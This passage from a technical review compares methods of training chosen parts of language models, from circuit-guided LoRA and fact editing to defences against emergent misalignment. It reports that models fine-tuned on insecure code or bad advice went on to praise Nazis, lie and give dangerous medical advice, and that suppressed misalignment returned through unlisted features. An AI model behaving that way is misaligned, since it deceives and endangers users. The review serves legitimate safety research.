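| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.46% over standard LoRA. This matches the mean difference, in percentage points, between CircuitLoRA and rank-16 LoRA across these five tasks and four other ranges of addition and subtraction. Number sequences alone account for about 40% of the total gain. The average advantage over random layers is larger, at 4.0 points, which is good evidence that the choice of layers affected accuracy. When the researchers doubled the higher rank to 64 and raised the lower one to 32, the average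 gain over rank-32 LoRA was only 1.2 points.

The learning rate may also have helped. On most tasks, CircuitLoRA trained the selected layers at a higher rate than the others, and the paper doesn't specify whether the runs with random layers did the same.

CircuitLoRA gives the selected layers higher-rank adapters, but it also trains the other layers, and even a rank-8 adapter can alter a layer's output for every token. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers. The five selected layers have 5 × 32 = 160 units of rank and the other nineteen have 19 × 8 = 152, so almost half of the adapter capacity is outside the selected layers. Wang and colleagues measured only arithmetic, so their results do not show whether the model retained its other skills.

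The method also requires an initial fine-tuning run to find the circuit that training will produce. One attempt to avoid this run, for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, combined the circuits for the separate operations. Selecting layers from the combined circuit gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the problem's own circuit and 62.3% for random layers. The circuits for simpler skills can thus help to choose layers for a compound skill, but finding them still requires training the model on the simpler skills first.

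### Choosing ranks in advance or updating the choice

In *IFCLoRA*, Zhang, Liu and Cheng (2026) set the ranks without a first fine-tuning run. Using 128 examples, they switch off one attention matrix at a time and measure how much the outputs of later matrices change, which gives a graph of influence between matrices. A matrix scores high if many strong paths connect it to both the input and the output. They adjust each score slightly for how sensitive the loss is to the matrix's activations, then give higher-scoring matrices higher ranks within a fixed total.

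On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 72.53% accuracy with IFCLoRA, compared with 67.78% with standard LoRA, and LLaMA-2-7B reached 55.62%, compared with 42.08%. Part of the gain comes from the special starting values IFCLoRA gives the adapters. To isolate the effect of placement, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary starting values and compared the chosen ranks with the same ranks shuffled among the matrices.

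| Ranks, with ordinary starting values | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (standard LoRA) | 67.78% | 42.08% |
| Unequal, shuffled | 68.84% | 46.37% |
| Unequal, as chosen | 71.14% | 51.66% |

Placement therefore added 2.3 points in one model and 5.3 in the other. The shuffled ranks also beat equal ranks, so some of the advantage doesn't come from putting capacity in the right place. Finding the ranks took 34 minutes, in addition to about three and a half hours of training. Every attention matrix still gets an adapter of at least rank 2, so IFCLoRA, like CircuitLoRA, doesn't confine the update to the circuit.

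Both methods choose which parts to train before the main training run. According to Prakash and colleagues, *Fine-tuning is subgraph search* (2025), by Li, Gao and colleagues, treats fine-tuning itself as a way of identifying the part of the network relevant to a task. If that part emerges during training, it makes sense to update the selection as training proceeds.

*Parameter Importance is Not Static* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested such updates for the opposite purpose, protecting important weights while a model learns several tasks in stages. The method froze the 1% of weights with the largest recent squared gradients and updated the selection every 500 steps. LLaMA-3-8B then scored 61.8% on GSM8K, compared with 59.2% when the frozen set stayed the same and 55.6% after full fine-tuning on all the tasks together. Updating the selection also gave better results on the other four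 tasks. This supports updating which weights are frozen, but doesn't show that updating which weights are trained would help as much.

### Separating circuits before training them

Training one skill can disturb another that shares its circuit, however carefully a developer selects the components. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, measured this with patterns of logical reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B. One pattern might be "if A then B, and if B then C, so if A then C", filled in with different subjects. They trained the model on one pattern at a time and recorded how much its accuracy on the others changed. The change tended to be larger for patterns whose circuits were more like the trained pattern's.

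They then tried to make the circuits less alike before teaching the model anything new. Their method, REdit, estimates how much each connection contributes to each pattern. It then trains the model to make these estimates more similar for examples of the same pattern and less similar for different patterns. Extra terms in the training objective are meant to preserve the model's existing answers. After this training, they use ordinary LoRA to correct a pattern.

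The table compares this with LoRA alone. Generality is accuracy on further examples of the corrected pattern, and locality is how well the model keeps its performance on other patterns.

| Difficulty | Generality, before | Generality, LoRA | Generality, REdit | Locality, LoRA | Locality, REdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 60.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 84.9% | 94.3% |
| Middle | 53.2% | 58.4% | 64.8% | 91.5% | 94.3% |
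| Hardest | 45.1% | 50.1% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |

REdit improved both measures at every difficulty level, most on the easiest problems. It also helped with patterns that the researchers had left out of the separation stage. However, this stage is itself a form of training and could have side effects that tests of logic and school mathematics would miss. It also needs examples of the patterns to be separated, so a developer has to know in advance which skills might interfere.

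## Does it matter which parts are chosen for training?

When selective training does better than full fine-tuning, the reason may be that it trains the right weights, or simply that it trains fewer of them. A random control separates the two:

located − full = (random − full) + (located − random)

Each name stands for the score of one training run on the same test. The first bracket is the gain from training less of the network, and the second is the gain from choosing well which parts to train. Finding the parts behind a behaviour is worth the effort only if the second bracket is clearly positive. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because training 64 randomly chosen heads produced most of pinpoint tuning's gain in truthfulness, and Constructive Circuit Amplification improved mathematics performance about as much without its mask.

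A fair control has to match the number of trained weights as well as the number of components. An MLP matrix holds far more weights than one head's query matrix, so a random selection with a different mix of the two may train a much larger or smaller share of the model.

### Locating a fact and changing it

The doubt goes back to work on editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching that earlier researchers had used to decide which layers to edit. It has three steps:

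1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Restore the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measure how much of the probability returns.

A layer scores 1 if restoring it and its neighbours brings back all of the probability, and 0 if it brings back none. A high score suggests that information about the fact passes through that part of the network.

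Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP matrix. They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and repeated each edit at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Facts with a high tracing score at a layer were generally not easier to change there, as they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing score and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

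Part of this is a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But the result was similar when Hase and colleagues erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them, and when they fine-tuned one or five layers instead of using ROME. Across the variants they tried, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

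The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but causal tracing did not help in choosing one. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute.

### Edits that survive a change of format

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but attribute this to the kind of localisation it performs. They argue that methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to find the parts that extract a stored fact and turn it into an answer. Editing those parts can leave the fact in the model, so a different question may still elicit it. They therefore tried to locate the MLP layers that look up the fact before it is extracted.

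For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the sport, and chose the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. The residual stream carries information forward, so a probe may succeed at every layer after the model looks up the sport, but its accuracy should rise at the layers that add this information. For more varied facts, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then to find the MLPs that act through those components.

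They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only the chosen components. The loss rewarded the new false answers, correct answers about other facts, and good predictions of ordinary text. The located and random selections had the same number of parameters.

The clearest results came from changing the sports of 16 or 64 chosen athletes. Guo and colleagues tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used in training, and found that models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than those edited elsewhere. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so any recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. Models edited at the parts chosen by causal tracing recovered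 up to 63% of the "forgotten" facts, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers.

The advantage did not appear when the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf, where most selections worked about equally well. The retraining test was also informative only for the chosen athletes, because the other facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn regardless of which parts had been trained. Guo and colleagues still report that their conclusions hold against random selections, including one drawn only from MLPs. The MLP-only control matters because the lookup layers contain no attention heads, so their advantage might otherwise have come only from MLPs being a better place to edit facts.

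### Does a circuit found before training still apply afterwards?

The facts in these experiments were in the model from the start. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues asked whether a circuit is still a good guide when training makes the model better at a task. They compared three ways of training Mistral-7B:

- Free: full fine-tuning.
- Located: finding the task's circuit in the original model, then training only its 800 components and freezing the rest.
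- Random: training 800 random components, with the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices.

A component here is a single weight matrix, and 800 of them make up about a fifth of the total. The five target tasks included arithmetic, true-or-false logic and choosing the right pronoun. In each run, the loss also rewarded correct answers on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to test retention.

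Chen and colleagues followed the circuits during training with three measures. Circuit distance adds up how much the importance of each connection changes:

distance = Σ |I_after − I_before|

where I is the effect on the output of patching that connection. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between two circuits found from different samples of the same data, so a low value means that the model has not settled on one mechanism. For circuit conflict, they wrote the circuits of the target task and the retention task as logical conditions on which components must be active. They then used a solver to count the conditions in the smallest contradictory set.

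On arithmetic, training the located components gave higher accuracy than free training and fewer conflicts. But it had no substantial advantage over training random ones. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000, and arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for both kinds of selection. They report that the located components did better than random ones at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but by then they were training nearly 80% of the network's components. (Their account of the overall gain is inconsistent. The text describes arithmetic accuracy as no higher than before training, while a table of free training shows a rise of 32.57 points.)

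Their explanation is that the original circuit contains only some of the parts that the trained model will use, and that freezing the others blocks learning, which cancels the benefit of a good choice. To test this, they found the circuit in a model that had already completed unrestricted training and used it to choose which components of the original model to train. Training these components gave substantially better results on both arithmetic and retention than training those in the original model's circuit. The choice of components can therefore matter, but choosing them this way saves nothing because a developer must first fully train a model.

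### Knowledge and skills

Other researchers had reported that training located components worked much better than training random ones, particularly for unlearning, which is training a model to forget something. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because unlearning usually targets factual knowledge, which relies heavily on MLPs, and that MLP circuits change less during training than attention circuits do. They compared forgetting WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, with forgetting induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

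| Task and training | Forgetting | Retention | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, free | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.841 | 0.575 |
| Biology, random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.124 | 0.956 |
| Biology, located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.052 | 0.739 |
| Induction, free | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.248 | 0.895 |
| Induction, random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.587 | 1.055 |
| Induction, located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.559 | 1.113 |

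Forgetting is one minus accuracy on the task to be forgotten, so higher is better in the first two columns of numbers. For biology, training the located components improved forgetting by 0.051 over free training. Training fewer components accounted for 0.031 of this gain, and choosing which ones to train accounted for 0.020. For induction, the total gain was 0.082, but the choice accounted for only 0.003. Chen and colleagues expected this pattern, but a difference of two percentage points on one knowledge task is weak evidence for a general rule. Free training also had the best retention on biology.

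Their measurements during free training provide broader support:

| Task | Kind | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Skill | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | Skill | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | Factual knowledge | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE | Factual knowledge | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Distances in this table are in units of 10⁻⁵. Attention circuits changed more than MLP circuits on all four tasks. Some of that gap may come from the measure, because distance is summed over connections and attention has many more components, with four matrices per head against two per MLP block. Both kinds of circuit changed less for factual knowledge than for the other tasks, and this comparison between tasks avoids the problem.

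### Do circuits move or only change strength?

Other studies have found that fine-tuning mostly keeps existing circuits. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, the ability to follow things mentioned in a text, which improves when a model trains on mathematics. Largely the same circuit tracked entities before and after this training. With the fine-tuned weights, the original model's circuit performed better than the whole original model. The improvement came mainly from better handling of information about the correct entity's position.

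Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had trained further to follow users' requests. They gave each model a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and checked whether it went on to repeat the statement or answered from memory. Instruction tuning made the models much more sceptical. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of prompts on which the model followed the false statement fell from 67.5% to 26.3%. (The scepticism almost disappeared when a longer and more convincing passage made the same claim.)

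Despite this change in behaviour, the same attention heads remained important. The researchers measured overlap as the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so two lists of ten heads with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap between the important heads before and after tuning was 0.60 to 0.82. Connections overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61, as in the earlier study of arithmetic circuits, where connections also changed more than nodes. The heads were also causally important. Removing the top five that favour the prompt lowered the base models' rate of following false statements by 31 to 83 points, while removing five random heads from the same half of the network changed it by an average of at most three points. Pandere and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had changed the strength of existing heads rather than bringing new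 ones into use.

If Chen and colleagues are right about attention, the attention heads in both studies should have been the parts most likely to move. One explanation is that the models could already do these tasks. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, attention distance during free training was 0.89 to 1.12 for three tasks that Mistral-7B already did well, and 1.35 to 1.89 for three that it did badly.

The measures also differ. Suppose a circuit has two connections, with effects of 0.5 and 0.3 before training and 0.2 and 0.7 afterwards. The circuit distance is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, but the overlap is complete because the same two connections still make up the circuit. Chen and colleagues would count this as movement, whereas Pandere and colleagues would count it as a change of strength.

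However, neither explanation is enough. Chen, Zhu and Wang, who also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, later compared the 50 most important components of Mistral-7B before and after full fine-tuning on four tasks. Only 18% to 24% were the same, an overlap of at most 0.14 on the measure used by Pandere and colleagues. The model could already do three of these tasks fairly well. Two differences between the studies remain. Chen, Zhu and Wang ranked single matrices, so a head could stay important while its most important matrix changed. They also trained on one narrow task at a time, whereas instruction tuning uses a broad mixture. No study has yet varied these two differences separately.

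Even a circuit that stays in place may not be the best one to train. The studies of entity tracking and false statements compared finished models, and neither tested whether training only the important heads works better than training random ones.

### Predicting the later circuit

Chen, Zhu and Wang's remedy is to estimate which parts will matter after training and train those. They use the brief probing run described earlier to extrapolate each component's attribution-patching score:

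E_later ≈ E_now + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

Here E_now is the component's score in the original model, Δθ is the change in the weights during the probing run, S is the rate at which the score changes as the weights change, and K is how many times further the full training is likely to go. The later score is the present score plus the average of the rates of change at the start and end of the expected path, times the path's length. The formula estimates the score attribution patching would give if the weights kept moving in the same direction.

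The earlier neuron h = w·x, whose weight w starts at zero, shows what this adds. With inputs of 1 and −1 and a gradient of 0.5, its attribution score is (w − (−w)) × 0.5 = w. This is zero at the start, so ordinary patching would rank the neuron last. The score rises by 1 for each unit increase in w, so S = 1. If the probing run moves w to 0.02 and K is 50, the predicted score is 0 + ½(1 + 1) × 50 × 0.02 = 1, which is the neuron's true score once w reaches 1.

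The right K depends on the task, and the researchers average the results for ten random values. They compared their predictions with fully fine-tuned models and found that values from 10 to 80 worked for tasks the model mostly failed at first, while values below 10 worked for tasks it could partly do. They later trained a small network to predict K, but its training examples also came from fully fine-tuned models. A longer probing run did not help, as using 1% of the data gave better predictions than using 10%, though one or two examples were too few.

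They used the predictions in two ways. The first trains only the highest-scoring 20% of individual weights. The second applies LoRA to every matrix but gives higher-scoring matrices a higher rank. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on logic and arithmetic.

| How the parts were chosen | Weights, logic | Weights, arithmetic | LoRA ranks, logic | LoRA ranks, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.27% | 15.66% | 99.73% | 71.83% |
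| Random | 88.31% | 43.77% | 99.64% | 76.41% |
| Original model | 87.49% | 55.83% | 99.75% | 83.52% |
| After the probing run | 92.76% | 87.16% | 99.96% | 99.60% |
| Extrapolated | 98.51% | 98.79% | 100% | 100% |

These results are much more favourable to localisation than those in *Navigating by Old Maps*. On arithmetic, even choosing parts by their scores from the original model beat choosing at random, by 12 points for weights and 7 for LoRA ranks. Most of the further gain came from the probing run. Extrapolation added 11.6 points for weights but only 0.4 for LoRA ranks, though Chen, Zhu and Wang report that it helped more as the arithmetic became harder.

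The comparison with full fine-tuning is less convincing. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so the 15.66% in the first row is about chance, which suggests that the full run failed. All the methods used the same learning rate and number of epochs, which may have suited full fine-tuning badly. CircuitLoRA, the method from the previous section that gives some layers higher ranks, also reached 98.60% on arithmetic. The researchers suggest that their second version may owe much of its success to LoRA's suitability for such simple tasks.

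It is also unclear whether the method works by predicting the later circuit. On the four tasks tested, 28% to 36% of the top 50 predicted components were in the top 50 after full fine-tuning. Scores from the original model identified 18% to 24%, so the predictions were better but still missed about two thirds. Scores taken directly after the probing run identified 18% to 22%, no better than the original scores, yet they produced far better results on arithmetic. The overlap tests used different tasks, so these findings don't contradict each other, but the probing run may help simply by showing which weights change most when training on the data.

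Chen, Zhu and Wang also tested larger models on problems with five or six arithmetic steps. In Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, their method had the highest accuracy of the localisation methods compared. The time to find the components grew faster than model size, though the total time stayed among the lowest. The random control covers only Mistral-7B and the target tasks, so it doesn't show whether a better choice of parts also improves retention. All the tasks have single-token answers, and the researchers name longer answers as an open problem.

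### Important heads and trainable heads

Nur'aini and colleagues tested retention against matched controls. They trained the roughly 63 heads in their Indonesian sentiment circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, and the normalisation layers, to classify sentiment in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. This updated 2.4% of the model's parameters. They used 25 to 100 examples per language and repeated every run with four random seeds.

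Three control runs trained the same number of heads, chosen differently. One used random heads from outside the circuit, another used heads with relevance scores near zero, and the third used heads with negative scores, meaning that those heads made the right answer less likely. The table shows averages over the four languages and all training sizes.

| Test | Before | Circuit | Random | Near-zero | Negative | LoRA | Full |
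|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, new languages | 49.8% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 53.2% | 50.3% | 55.3% |
| Sentiment, Indonesian | 73.5% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 65.5% | 69.7% | 73.0% | 62.4% |
| Emotion, Indonesian | 41.3% | 40.2% | 36.1% | 39.4% | 32.9% | 41.1% | 6.1% |
| Topic of a text | 51.3% | 69.3% | 64.3% | 58.7% | 69.2% | 48.5% | 12.2% |
| Edits that keep the sentiment | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.9% | 62.0% | 64.1% | 63.0% | 60.1% |
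| Edits that reverse the sentiment | 81.0% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 81.9% | 73.8% | 82.5% | 48.0% |

In the new languages, training the circuit beat training random heads by less than one point. Training random heads preserved slightly more of the original Indonesian skill, possibly because it left the sentiment circuit unchanged. The circuit had a larger lead on the other tests, by four points on emotions and five on topics. However, this lead depends on the choice of control, since training the heads with negative scores matched the circuit on topics but did much worse on emotions.

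Topic scores rose well above their starting level in several runs, so the topic test measures more than retention. Training on sentiment may have taught the model to answer in the expected format.

Full fine-tuning transferred best but badly damaged the other abilities. It also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on Indonesian Wikipedia from 14 to 136. As in Chen, Zhu and Wang's study, all the methods used the same learning rate, so full fine-tuning might have done less harm at a lower one.

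The researchers also trained the circuit's heads without the normalisation layers. Accuracy in the new languages hardly changed (54.2%), and the model kept more of its Indonesian skill (71.9%). One would expect this if training the normalisation layers disturbs every head that reads from them.

In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, the random heads did even better. They matched the circuit in the new languages (both 58.7%) and on Indonesian sentiment (77.1% against 77.0%), and beat it on topics (70.3% against 68.5%). The circuit did better only on emotion (36.8% against 33.5%). Training the random heads therefore worked about as well as training the circuit, although they had contributed little to the original skill. Before this training, removing them had cut Indonesian accuracy by only 4.3%, while removing the circuit had cut it by 53.9%.

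Nur'aini and colleagues repeated the experiment on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, with English as the original language. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the three sets of control heads averaged 64.5% in the new languages and 73.3% in English, while the circuit scored 63.5% and 72.0%. In Llama-3.2-1B, which was not much better than guessing at this task, the control heads and the circuit scored the same in the new languages, and the circuit scored about one point higher in English.

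Nur'aini and colleagues call this recruitment, meaning that training makes spare heads perform the task instead of changing the heads that already perform it. However, they chose their random heads only from outside the circuit, so a developer would have to find the circuit first to avoid it. A random draw from all heads would include some circuit heads, and the experiments don't show how well that would work.

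## Can constraints on internal features stop narrow training from spreading?

If spare heads can learn a task as well as the heads that already perform it, freezing some weights may not prevent an unwanted behaviour, because training can produce it through other weights. An alternative is to train all the weights but limit how far chosen features or directions in the activations can change. Researchers have tried this mainly against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data changes a model's behaviour broadly.

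Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter, because the original tests found no broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

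Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain the spread in terms of personas, the characters a model can write as:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) · P(persona | prompt)

Every example of insecure code fits a malicious programmer persona, so training makes that persona more likely on every prompt, including prompts about history. Suppose the malicious persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time and the model's other personas never do. If training raises the malicious persona's probability from 0.1% to 25%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.08% to 20%. On this account, a developer could stop the spread by holding down the internal features that represent the persona.

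### Penalising a short list of features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder that describes the output of layer 20 (of 32) with about 131,000 features. To find the features that control the misbehaviour, they made a misaligned version of the model by training it on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. They then narrowed the list in three steps:

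1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour, and kept the 250 features whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
2. They steered both models with each of these features. Pushing the original model towards the misaligned model's activations should cause misbehaviour, and pushing the misaligned model back should repair it. They shortlisted the features with the largest effects.
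3. They tried each shortlisted feature at many strengths, allowed at most 10% of answers to become incoherent, and kept the 20 features that controlled misbehaviour best.

They then fine-tuned the original model again, using LoRA in every layer, with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_target + λ · L_block

L_block = Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)²

z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. The left-hand sum covers features that rose in the misaligned model, and the right-hand sum covers those that fell. If a feature in the left-hand sum has z₀ = 2, an activation of 2.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, while 1.5 adds nothing, so training can change the feature freely in the harmless direction.

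The model was meant to learn to give bad financial advice without misbehaving on other subjects. This is a demanding test because the target behaviour is itself a kind of misbehaviour. On 29 prompts that were not used to choose the features, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time without the penalty, 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000. At the highest setting, 12% of its answers were incoherent. The penalty worked better when Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze every layer above layer 20. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%, with little change in incoherence.

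Penalising the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from training on other data, such as bad health, legal and career advice. Averaged over six domains, a penalty strength (λ) of 13,000 reduced misaligned answers by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% relative to training without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced misalignment by up to 95%.

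The choice of features mattered more here than the choice of heads did in several of the earlier studies. Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, but this is a weak control because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so penalising them may constrain almost nothing. As a better comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the 20 features whose activations had changed most, which they selected without steering tests. This reduced misalignment, but much less than penalising the features that had passed the tests.

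### How the misalignment came back

Those results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the listed features were still under control and something else brought the misalignment back.

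Misalignment also returned when the layers above layer 20 were frozen, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers, which a penalty at layer 20 can't directly restrain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also took a model in which misalignment had returned and, for every token it wrote, replaced the output of layer 20 with the original model's. The misaligned answers disappeared, although the later layers kept their changed weights. The harmful signal must therefore already have been present at layer 20, probably in features not on the list.

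A second search, run on the model where misalignment had returned, supports this. It found new layer-20 features that could still cause or repair misbehaviour. Their average combined effect was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the original 20 features. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower during long training.

The features' meanings might also have changed during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this is unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations accurately, but accurate reconstruction doesn't show that each feature has the same effect on behaviour as before.

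Blocking a feature can delay misbehaviour without preventing it. Suppose two features determine the amount of misbehaviour, m = h₁ + 0.2·h₂. Both start at zero, and the training loss is ½(1 − m)². With very small gradient steps, m initially rises at a rate of 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. If a penalty holds h₁ at zero, only h₂ can grow, and m initially rises at a rate of 0.2² = 0.04. This is 26 times slower, but m still approaches 1 if training continues. Similarly, when safety layers were frozen, harmful training still removed refusals by changing the other layers.

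### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations altogether while the model trains. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, each activation vector h becomes

h′ = h − (v·h)v

This ablation uses the same kind of projection as SaLoRA, but applies it to the whole activation instead of an adapter's output. The rest of the network can't recover the concept from the result, so training can't reduce the loss by strengthening the concept in that activation. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

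Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The developer has to identify the concept in advance, and nobody had predicted emergent misalignment. Removing the concept can also hurt performance if the task legitimately depends on it. For example, a model that reviews code needs some representation of what an attacker might do.

Their own method, GRASP, leaves the existing representation in place and tries to stop training from adding to it. They first fine-tune the model normally with LoRA. For each adapted matrix, they find the strongest single pattern in the update, which reads from one direction v and writes to another direction u. They then discard that run and train again from the start, removing this pattern from every gradient G:

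G′ = G − (uᵀGv) · uvᵀ

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and retained 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, it cut the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice to about a fifth.

GRASP doesn't need a label for the concept, but it relies on the unwanted persona dominating the first update. If the task dominates instead, the method may block the learning the developer wants. The AdamW optimizer can also bring back some of the pattern that GRASP removed, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

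### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The direction, called a persona vector v, is a difference between average activations, like the sycophancy directions described earlier. For "evil", it compares answers given as an evil assistant with answers given as a good one. During training, the activation h becomes

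h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. It seems odd that adding a trait should prevent a model from learning it. The reason is that training corrects only the gap between the model's output and the data, and the added vector already fills some of that gap. Suppose h is the amount of the trait that the model itself produces, starting at zero, and the data contain an amount of 1. With the loss ½(h + α − 1)², the results are:

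| Amount added (α) | Gradient at the start | h after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

With no vector added, the model learns the trait. With α = 1, the vector supplies the full amount of the trait, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. With α = 2, the vector supplies too much, so training pushes the model's own contribution, h, below its starting level. Only h remains after the developer removes the vector.

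*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on malicious answers. The cosine similarity between the persona vector and the direction in which training pushed the activations was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with steering at α = 2. After training, the model's "evil" score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 91.7 without steering, 33.3 with α = 2 and 2.8 with α = 9. Adding a random vector of the same length as the one used at α = 2 barely reduced the trait.

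The reversal only partly explains why preventative steering works. When Grant and colleagues trained without steering but removed the gradient's component along the evil direction in every layer, the model scored 89.6, almost as high as the 90.0 from ordinary training. Evidently the model can learn the trait through other directions, as the return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM also suggests. Removing the same component during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so more than half of the protection remained and must have another cause. Preventative steering also failed for hallucination despite a large reversal, reducing the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

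Preventative steering can also suppress harmless learning. Grant and colleagues tested this by training a model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 50.8% after training with steering at α = 2.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventative steering with a method that constrains no features and instead mixes in 5% of ordinary, helpful examples. The examples chosen were those that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B on general questions ("broad"), where lower is better, and on the subject of the training data ("narrow"), where a high figure means that the model learned its task.

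| Training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, steering | Broad, mixed data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, steering | Narrow, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

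On average, steering reduced broad misalignment by 96.6%, and the mixed data reduced it by 94.3%. But steering also blocked much of the narrow learning in three of the four cases, probably because giving bad advice itself expresses the trait. In their own comparison over six domains, which did not include mixed data, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM preserved more of the target behaviour than preventative steering did for a similar reduction in misalignment.

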